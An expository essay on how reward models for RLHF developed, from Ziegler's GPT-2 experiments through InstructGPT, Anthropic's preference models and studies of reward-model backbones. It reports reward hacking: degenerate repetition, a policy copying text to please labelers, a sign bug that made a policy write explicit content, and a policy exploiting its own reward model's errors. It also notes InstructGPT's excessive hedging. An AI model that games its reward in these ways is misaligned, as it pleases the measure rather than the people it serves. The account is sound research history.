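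The researchers kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalized the policy for moving away from it. The original network had learned from 30,000 songs, and 63% of the notes it produced belonged to excessive repetitions. Training with both the rules and the penalty reduced that share to close to zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A version trained on the rules without the penalty drifted so far that the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, no higher than for notes picked at random from the 38 options.

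The same method didn't make up for a bad reward. When the team moved on to designing drug-like molecules, they noticed that the model could score well by writing a single nitrogen atom again and again, or a long string of carbons. They had to add penalties for both by hand.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to chatbots. The policy learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations and couldn't test new replies on people, so its estimates of future reward were least reliable for replies unlike those in the recordings. An algorithm that seeks the highest estimate tends to pick exactly those replies. Staying close to a pretrained model kept the policy's replies more like the ones it had learned from. The reward came from signals such as a user's mood and the length of the conversation,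 because the researchers thought that asking users to press buttons would not scale.

Ziegler's team took over the penalty and paid people for labels. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to output y after text x, and ρ(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives to it. The policy's reward is then

R = r − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

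For Reddit summaries, β was 0.03. Suppose the log ratio for a summary is 20, so the policy is e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely to write it as the starting model is. Over 75 tokens, that is an average factor of only 1.3 per token. The penalty is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. This is moderate, because the team had scaled the rewards to a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs. A summary that scores 1 higher than a typical one would still gain 0.4 after the penalty. For news articles, β was 0.1, and the same log ratio would give a penalty of 2. If the policy is less likely than the starting model to write a summary, the log ratio is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus.

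There is an exact formula for the best possible policy under this reward. If one output had a higher R than another, the policy could gain by giving it more probability, which would raise its ratio and so lower its R. The gain runs out when every output has the same R, and solving for π gives

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β)

The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that depends on the score. If the starting model gives two summaries equal probability and one scores 0.3 higher, the best policy is e^3, or about 20, times as likely to produce that one when β is 0.1, and e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely when β is 0.03. When β is small, a small difference in score, which may well be an error in the reward model, can therefore almost entirely determine which summary the best policy produces. The trained policies didn't reach this optimum in two million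 outputs. In a test where the team could estimate the best achievable reward, their policy scored clearly below it, though further training closed most of the gap.

The team used the penalty to keep some variety in the outputs and to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model had been trained on. For the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, since the labelers judged only style and the team relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a policy that was supposed to write cheerful stories produced strings of words like "easily easily easily".

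Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore set a target distance and adjusted β automatically by at most 2% at each step, raising it when the policy was too far from the starting model and lowering it when it was too close.

### Style from 5,000 choices

For the style tasks, the team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books. The model then continued a short excerpt from a novel. Labelers chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other.

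Before paying human labelers, the team ran a controlled test with a smaller GPT-2 of 124 million parameters. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews stood in for the labeler and always picked the continuation it scored as most positive. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score.

When GPT-2 was tuned with 5,000 human choices, labelers preferred its continuations to the untuned model's for 88% of excerpts in the sentiment task and 86% in the descriptive one. Using 20,000 choices made almost no difference, and for sentiment even 2,500 gave good results. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station where a senior constable is studying some papers. The untuned model continued with an ordinary question or a greeting, while in the tuned model's versions the constable smiled, plainly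 pleased to see them.

The policy trained on human choices also beat the one trained on the review classifier, in 77% of excerpts. The human labelers had judged how happy passages of fiction were, which was the intended target, while the classifier had learned to recognize good product reviews.

So few labels were probably enough because GPT-2 already represented the quality that people were judging. Training would then have had to pick out and weight that representation, instead of building one from nothing as it did with the Atari labels. Ziegler's team connect the result to earlier work in which a model trained only to generate text could classify sentiment from very few labelled examples.

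### Smart copiers

The summarization tasks used Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The team collected up to 60,000 labels for each task. To test the results, they had labelers from the same pool compare summaries of 1,024 texts. Three labelers judged each comparison, and the system preferred by the majority won. The table shows how often the policy trained on 60,000 labels won.

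| Rival summaries | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 with supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then the same reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

A 96% win rate against human writers would be remarkable for a 2019 model, and Ziegler's team called it worrisome. The last row helps explain the result. Labelers liked the policy's summaries slightly less than the text's opening sentences, which can be copied without any learning.

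The team called the fine-tuned policy a "smart copier". It copied 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries word for word from the source. It began 28% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but almost never did so when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "ok so". The team couldn't attribute the skipped greetings to the reward model, because the untuned GPT-2 skipped them too.

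Copying did have the advantage of accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries per data set for statements that the source didn't support. For the policy that copied, 26 of 30 summaries were accurate on Reddit and 29 of 30 on news. The policy that had gone through supervised fine-tuning first copied far less (6% of sentences on Reddit and 30% on news), and only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. It paraphrased badly, swapping names or joining sentences that didn't belong together. Labelers who cared about accuracy had good reason to prefer the copies, and the researchers had instructed them to mark down invented content but had given no instructions about copying.

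That can't be the whole explanation, because labelers also preferred copied text in a comparison that involved no reward model. They chose a text's first three sentences over its human-written reference summary 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% for news. Ziegler's team concluded that many labelers were probably checking mainly whether a summary was copied. This is much faster than checking whether it is right, because a labeler can safely approve a copied sentence without going back to the text.

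So the reward model had learned the labelers' preference well, but the labels measured the wrong thing. A better backbone would presumably have learned the same preference, perhaps faster. The evaluation couldn't catch the problem because the same pool of people labeled the training data and judged the results. The team warned that such a test shows only that the policy pleases the labelers.

### How far people agreed

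The labelers were freelancers working through the company Scale AI. Two labelers given the same four options chose the same one 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% of the time for Reddit summaries, compared with 25% by chance. Even two of the paper's authors agreed with each other only about 61% of the time on both tasks.

Agreement was lower for sentiment, and that task went well, so low agreement alone doesn't explain the copying. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of labels, but a shortcut that many labelers share is a consistent pattern, which a network learns.

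The appendix has a hint of this. For sentiment, labelers agreed with the authors (44%) somewhat more than with one another (38%), as one would expect if they were doing the same task less carefully. For summaries it was the other way round, 38% with the authors and 46% with one another. The margins of error are up to five points, so this is only suggestive. (The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers, which doesn't match the appendix.)

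Ziegler's team published their agreement rates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), which surveys the problem from the translation side, was therefore unfair to say that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the comparisons in this line of work. However, an agreement rate measures only consistency, which can be very high when labelers all take the same shortcut.

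Ziegler's team suggested giving labelers a less ambiguous task than making an overall choice between summaries. If one summary leaves out a fact and another has a clumsy sentence, a labeler may reasonably choose either. If the task is to describe one problem with a summary, two labelers can name different problems and still accept each other's answers.

### Labelling during training or before it

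Labelling can be online, where people judge the policy's latest outputs throughout training, or offline, where they judge only the starting model's outputs, collected before the policy begins to learn. The Atari experiments had strongly supported online labelling, because a reward model trained only on early play could end up rewarding endless rallies in Pong.

Online data collection made no difference for style. Labelers preferred the offline policy to the online one in 50% of excerpts for sentiment and 48% for description. The starting model already wrote both cheerful and gloomy continuations, so its outputs covered the range the reward model needed, and the penalty kept the policy from moving far outside that range.

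For summaries, online labelling did better. With 60,000 labels each, the online policy beat the offline policy in 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% on news articles. The offline policy's summaries were also often inaccurate. This evidence is limited because it comes from single training runs, and the paper warns that part of the difference may be noise. In the same tests, the policy trained on 60,000 Reddit labels won only 40% of comparisons with the one trained on 30,000.

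Online labelling was also difficult to run. Labelling, reward training and policy training all depended on one another, so a bug in any of them stopped the whole system. By the time quality checks identified a careless labeller, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's answers. Ziegler's team partly blame these difficulties for their failure to notice the copying shortcut. For later work they planned to collect labels in batches and keep the reward model frozen between batches.

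### Why the two networks stayed separate

The reward model and the policy both began as GPT-2, so it was natural to try one network with two outputs, one for the next token and one for the score. This would save computation and might make the reward harder to exploit, since the reward model could use anything the policy learned about language.

Several attempts to share one network between the policy and the reward model failed because the policy trained on two million outputs, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. With a single pass through the labels, it was hard to keep the network scoring well as policy updates continued. Repeating the labels many times brought back the overfitting that the single pass was meant to prevent. Ibarz's team had also found shared weights unstable on Atari.

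Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, later designed a single model that writes answers and scores them. They tried a plain linear head, which they trace back to the 2018 GPT paper, and two larger ones. Their loss trains the writing and the scoring together on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and penalizes moving the weights away from their original values. The model writes several candidate answers and the head picks one. The scores are never used as a reward for reinforcement learning, which avoids the imbalance that caused the attempt by Ziegler's team to fail, where two million policy outputs outnumbered the labels.

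### The sign error

One night, a mistake in Ziegler's code reversed the sign of the reward in a sentiment run. This alone would usually have produced gibberish. A minus sign in front of the whole of R turns the KL penalty into a payment for moving away from natural language, and the text falls apart. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so that the two errors presumably cancelled out for that term. The policy was then maximising

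−r − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

which rewards whatever people like least, in fluent English.

The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. The KL penalty worked as intended throughout, because it measures distance from the starting model regardless of what the reward favors. Ziegler's team suggested giving every labeler a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers in a Toyota factory can pull to halt the production line.

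## How did the reward head grow from summaries to any instruction?

The policies Ziegler's team trained mostly copied text, because many of their labelers seemed to reward copying. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that project, returned to Reddit summaries with much larger language models and a stricter way of collecting labels.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" used Reddit posts instead of news articles, because an article's opening sentences are hard to beat as a summary. It kept 123,169 of about three million posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens by the post's author. The narrow range of lengths made it harder for a policy to win comparisons just by writing more. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

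### Better labels

The labelers came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies. They began with paid training, in which they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. For each comparison, they first wrote down their interpretation of each summary without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. Then they read the post and marked their choice on a nine-point confidence scale. Hourly pay gave them no financial reason to rush, and the researchers dropped those who performed worst.

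The researchers collected labels in batches, as Ziegler's team had recommended. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on every label so far, trained new policies and sampled summaries for the next batch. The counts in their appendix add up to about 10,800 comparisons for the first version, 42,000 for the second and 47,000 for the third. The final version used 64,832. Later batches included summaries by policies trained on earlier reward models so, unlike the frozen reward model that produced endless Pong rallies, the final model learned from examples of what earlier versions had rewarded.

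On one subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the margins of error overlap. Agreement rose to about 95% when researchers discussed a comparison first, so some of the disagreement probably came from one reader noticing details that another missed.

A single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on the training comparisons that enough people had judged, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. The team still usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could collect more comparisons. Removing the labels that labelers were less sure of, or those from less reliable labelers, didn't make the reward model more accurate.

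### A reward head on a model like GPT-3

The team used networks with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, built like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They pretrained these networks on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them on summaries that Reddit posters had written of their own posts.

To make a reward model, they added a linear head with random weights to this fine-tuned summarizer. The larger model's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so its head has 4,097 parameters including the bias. The starting weights came from a normal distribution with a variance of 1/4,097. If the numbers in the hidden state have a typical size of 1, the first scores will also be about that size, so training doesn't begin with huge, meaningless gaps between the scores of different summaries.

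Training was a single pass through the comparisons in batches of 64, or about 1,013 updates. The result depended noticeably on the order of the data and the head's random starting weights, so the team trained three to ten versions and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons.

The policy started from the same summarizer and was trained with PPO and a KL penalty, as in Ziegler's work. PPO also needs a value function, a network that estimates from an unfinished summary what score the finished one will get. Ziegler's team had used one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues found that two separate networks earned more reward, and they started the value function as a copy of the reward model. This second use of the reward model later influenced the choice of its size for InstructGPT.

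### Summaries of Reddit posts and news

Labelers preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the references. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still. When labelers graded summaries individually from 1 to 7, they gave the top grade to 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from a supervised model of the same size.

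Length explains part of this. The trained policies wrote towards the upper end of the permitted range, and longer summaries cover more of a post. Adjusting for length lowers the policies' win rates by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the larger policy. Copying was no longer the explanation, since about 46% of the word pairs in the larger policy's summaries appeared in the post in the same order, slightly less than the 49% for the supervised model.

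Comparing 61% with 43% isn't quite a fair test of learning from comparisons, because the policies benefited from thousands of hours of careful labelling, while the supervised models had only summaries written by Reddit users. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer baseline would have used the same hours to write good examples, but they considered this too expensive.

They then gave the Reddit models news articles without any further training. Labelers graded the results from 1 to 7.

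| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy trained with human feedback did almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long. It had apparently learned something about summarizing in general, not just about summarizing Reddit posts.

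The article's first three sentences did best, as they had in Ziegler's tests. This time the researchers checked whether the labelers had been careless, and found that they had reasonably marked down poor references. They looked at 20 cases in which a labeler had graded the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference. The reference left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10, probably because news sites write these highlights for people who have already seen the headline.

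### What the reward model could detect

To find out what the reward models had learned, the team built pairs of summaries where they knew which was better. The table shows how often each model scored the better summary higher.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Three random sentences from the post, in order | Same sentences shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
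| Title of the post | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Title of the post | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference for a post that asks for no advice | Same reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The role swap is the most impressive result. Swapping who did what to whom keeps almost all the same words, so a formula that counts shared words gives the two summaries nearly the same score.

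The last row shows a shortcut that the smaller model learned. These posts came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The smaller model still scored the summary with the added question higher about two times in three, presumably because so many of its training posts did. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but was much worse at penalising a repeated title.

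Labelers also made small improvements to existing summaries, and other people judged the results without knowing which version had been edited. The larger reward model scored the improved version higher 83.7% of the time, and people preferred it 85.6% of the time. In one case, a labeler corrected a summary that wrongly said the writer no longer liked a girl, and the score rose by 0.64. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that increase gives the corrected version a 65% predicted chance of being preferred. Another labeler corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", and the score fell by 0.64.

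The average conceals a bias towards length. When the improvement made a summary longer, the larger model favoured it 89.2% of the time, about as often as people did (88.6%). When it made the summary shorter, the model favoured it only 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for people. (These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones, including 62.6% for shorter edits.)

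On news, the larger model's choice matched the labeler's 66.5% of the time, almost as often as two labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). This is weak evidence of human-level judgement, because always choosing the longer summary would have matched the labeler 62.4% of the time. In the main text, Stiennon and colleagues give 62.4% as the smaller reward model's accuracy, but this looks like a mistake, since their appendix lists 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for choosing the longer summary.

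ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries by the supervised models, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries by the trained policy, where a good measure would have been most useful. On these difficult pairs of summaries, the larger reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with one another. A reward model can still become unreliable if a policy trains against it for too long, an effect the same team also measured.

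### Larger models or more labels?

The team trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of model size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and each doubling of the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1.

Based on these two averages, going from 160 million to 13 billion parameters (a factor of 81, or 6.3 doublings) adds about 11 points, and going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons (three doublings) adds about 3. Matching one doubling of model size with labels alone would take about three times as many comparisons. Matching all 11 points would take more than a thousand times as many, or over 80 million for a team that already had 64,000.

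That last number is far outside the range of the experiment and only illustrates the difference in scale. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the labels come from individual people who often disagree. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single human.

Still, the result meant that a team could improve a reward model by using a larger pretrained model with the same labels. The Atari reward network had no pretraining, so better judgement had to come from more or better labels. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of what a larger network learns in pretraining.

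### An open replication

OpenAI didn't publish all the code behind these results, and other groups found them hard to reproduce. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole process with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They used three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and ran each with four random seeds. They also kept one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI's team had searched for a good rate at every stage.

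Larger reward models were again more accurate on held-out comparisons, and larger policies again won more often against the human-written reference summaries. The two larger policies also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. But the language model GPT-3.5 judged which summaries were better, so the replication supports the finding that larger models do better without independently confirming how much people liked the summaries.

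Held-out accuracy was also a harder test than it sounds, because to score well a reward model had to judge summaries from sources it hadn't trained on. The training comparisons covered 47 pairings of summary sources, such as one policy against the human references, and the held-out comparisons covered 241.

Huang and colleagues also explain that the software takes the score only from the reward head's output at the special token that marks the end of each summary. The head produces a number at every other token too, but these numbers are not usable as rewards because training compares only the scores at the end. In one example, they ranged from about −7 to 0.2 along the summary, and the score at the end marker was 0.65. The 2017 reward model, by contrast, gave every step of a clip its own reward and added them up.

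A common bug comes from using the end marker as the padding token, which software adds to shorter texts to make every text in a batch the same length. The training code ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end markers, and the summarizer never learns to stop.

### InstructGPT and requests from real users

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to whatever people asked of GPT-3. Most of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set came from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, and labelers wrote the rest. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Others asked for facts, ideas, conversation or a rewrite. Summaries, the only task in 2020, made up about 4%.

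About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked several outputs for each prompt. The team then used PPO to train the policy on the reward learned from these rankings. They called the trained policies InstructGPT and made them in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

The reward model had the usual linear head in place of the unembedding layer. The main text describes it as starting from the supervised model, but according to the appendix, the final version started from a GPT-3 model that the team had fine-tuned on public language tests, such as reading comprehension and multiple-choice science questions. They call this an accident of the project's history and report similar results when starting from plain GPT-3 or the supervised model.

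One reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the policies of all three sizes. In the summary work, the reward model and the policy were always the same size, but here the reward model was 29 times smaller than the largest policy. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could fit the comparisons better, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value function. Using two extra networks of that size would also have made PPO require far more compute. In early experiments, reward models with 6 billion parameters led to equally strong policies. Using the same reward model for every policy also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

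### Learning from a ranking

To save reading time, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each request. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The loss averages the Bradley–Terry loss over all of them:

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r_better − r_worse)

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. The fraction in front makes it an average, so a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than a prompt with 6. The software drops ties.

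Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model currently scores them 2, 0, 1 and −1. The model has B and C in the wrong order.

| Pair | Gap | Loss | Strength of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B over C | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| B over D | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| C over D | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

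The losses add up to 2.24, so the average is 0.37, and more than half of it comes from the one misordered pair. The corrections to each score also add up. B's pairs with C and D push its score up by 0.73 and 0.27, and its pair with A pushes it down by 0.12, for a net upward push of 0.88 before averaging. C's score gets a net downward push of the same size.

At first, the team treated every pair as a separate training example and shuffled them all together. The reward model then overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each of nine answers appears in eight pairs. One pass therefore updated the network on the same text up to eight separate times.

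The solution was to put all the pairs from one prompt in the same update. With nine answers, the network reads each answer once, computes nine scores and takes the 36 differences between them. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a lot, and training needed much less computation. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons, and the whole pass took about 520 updates.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers carry less information than 36 independent comparisons because some results follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a complete ranking holds at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent yes-or-no answers could hold. A ranking still holds far more than the label Ziegler's team used, in which people only picked the best output. Picking the best of nine gives at most 3.2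 bits.

### Whose preferences the reward model learned

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. For comparison, two labelers agreed about 73% of the time.

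The three-point loss is small, but all five groups came from the same screened pool and followed the same instructions. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The result is therefore evidence only about similar people doing the same job, and Ouyang and colleagues don't claim to have captured human values in general. In a separate check, they hired labelers from the same companies without the screening test, and these labelers also clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

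On prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples to get it to follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made something up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

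These results come from the whole method, so they can't be attributed to the reward model alone. Supervised fine-tuning alone clearly improved on GPT-3, and PPO added a further improvement. The whole method took little computation compared with pretraining. Training the largest policy with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is about 10²⁰ operations), while pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640.

The policies also learned to hedge, probably from the reward model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the unknown factors. The researchers had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They suspect that the labelers rewarded hedging in general and that the reward model learned to do the same.

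The team also used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the supervised model to keep, because the scores predicted people's preferences better than validation loss did. They even used the reward model to judge a contest between two of the researchers over who could write the best prompt for GPT-3. These uses carry a risk, since any bias in the reward model then affects the choice of baselines as well as the policy.

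The labelers still had conflicting instructions, to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. The researchers say they really cared about the test priorities. The reward model had therefore learned to put helpfulness first, and InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when it could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3.

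### Anthropic's preference models

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, another AI company, addressed this conflict directly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They called their reward models preference models and trained several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, nearly nine times the size of InstructGPT's reward model. Accuracy again rose fairly steadily with each doubling of model size or data.

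Their labelers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn, the labeler saw two replies, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. In the helpfulness task, labelers asked for any kind of help with text and chose the better reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply.

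The team gave the labelers much less guidance than OpenAI had, letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected labelers by spot-checking how well they wrote instead of measuring how often they agreed with the researchers. They hoped that a larger, more varied set of comparisons would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

Choosing the more harmful reply at each turn pushed conversations towards worse and worse behaviour, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and fewer examples of good replies to difficult requests. Bai and colleagues think this caused subtle problems in reinforcement learning.

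Because the team kept the two kinds of data apart, it could measure the conflict between them. A preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, which means it systematically ranked answers the wrong way round. This makes sense for the bank robbery, where a detailed plan is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. When the team trained one preference model on both sets, it learned to give high scores to help with ordinary requests and to polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger models did better on both sets at once, and their results depended less on the proportions of the mixture.

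Bai and colleagues also went back to collecting labels during training, which Ziegler's team had found hard to run. About once a week, they updated the preference model and the policies, then had labelers compare replies from the new policies. As the policies improved, these comparisons added the high-quality replies that the data had lacked. Labelers clearly preferred the resulting policies, and the benefit remained in a test that held the amount of data fixed. A weekly cycle was perhaps a sensible compromise, frequent enough to follow the policy but slow enough that a bug in one part didn't immediately stop everything else.

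To test how long a preference model's scores stay reliable as a policy trains on them, they split the comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained the policy on the first model's scores and used the second model's scores as a check. The two sets of scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first model. Larger preference models were more robust. The check can't detect errors that both halves of the data share, because those would raise both sets of scores.

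For much of training, the gain in score was also roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. A policy that had gained one point at a divergence of 4 would gain about two points by 16 and three by 36, so each further point requires a larger increase in divergence.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers replaced human labels for harmlessness with feedback from an AI system. They started with an assistant trained only on people's helpfulness comparisons and used the AI feedback to make it harmless.

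### One reward model for any request

Ziegler's team had trained a separate reward model for each task, and Stiennon's reward model judged only summaries. By 2022, one reward model could score the answer to almost any written request. Bai and colleagues also tested this on summaries, adding the comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues to their own conversation data. The combined preference model was as accurate on each kind of text as a model trained on that kind alone.

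The reward head itself had hardly changed, but the task had become part of the input. The Atari network had to infer its task from pixels and labels. InstructGPT's reward model received the same request the labeler saw, so it could score a rhyming answer high when the user had asked for a poem and low when the user had asked for a phone number.

That input did not include the instructions given to the labelers. The researchers had decided before labeling began whether to put helpfulness or harmlessness first, and the reward model could learn that priority only from the labelers' choices. To change it, the researchers would have had to collect new comparisons.

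## How much of a reward model's judgement comes from pretraining?

A reward model's backbone has already trained on billions of tokens of text before the reward model is trained on any comparisons. From that text it could have learned three things that help it judge answers: how to read them, which facts are true, and which style to prefer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and gets a bare "Canberra", a friendly paragraph that names Canberra, and a friendly paragraph that names Sydney. The reward model has to be able to read all three replies, and it must have learned that the capital is Canberra, which may not come up in any of its comparisons. It also needs some preference between the two correct replies, one curt and one friendly.

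A separate experiment could isolate each of these. To measure the ability to read, researchers would train the same transformer on the same comparisons twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. To measure knowledge, they would keep the comparisons fixed, change the backbone, and test the resulting reward models on questions with known answers. To find leanings, they would train two equally capable backbones on the same comparisons and then test both on a question with no right answer.

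### The missing control

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a text reward model from random weights, though one could easily be in an appendix. Researchers may have thought the result too obvious to check. According to *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), a paper on customizing reward models, such models "always require" a pretrained language model. Radford's team did train one architecture with and without pretraining, but on tasks such as classification, not on human preferences.

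*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) comes closest to a controlled test of pretraining's effect. Researchers trained a transformer to imitate human players of a video game, then built one reward model on its internal representations and another on the output of a single linear layer with random weights. The first predicted preferences better at every number of comparisons they tried. But the control lacked both the transformer and the training, so the result can't separate their effects. The training was also on the game itself, not on anything as broad as web text.

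It is hard to doubt that pretraining gives a reward model its ability to read, though the evidence is indirect. Ziegler's team got good results on style from 5,000 choices among short passages, and those passages probably didn't contain all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

### Forty backbones and one set of judgements

Changing a reward model's pretrained backbone is much easier than training the model from scratch. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) used 40 open chat models of up to about 10 billion parameters as backbones and trained a reward model from each with the same human judgements. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of nearly 3,000 pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. Among models of similar size, the best backbones scored 3% to 14% higher than Meta's Llama 3 models,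 the most common choice.

Since the judgements were the same, the backbones must account for most of this difference. Much of their effect seems to come from general ability. Scores on several ordinary language-model benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with reward-model accuracy. The correlation was most consistent for ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

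A backbone has usually had more than pretraining, though. Developers typically add supervised fine-tuning and other training before they release a chat model. Ahrabian and colleagues compared reward models built on four versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives each reward model's accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
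|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Meta's chat version | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |

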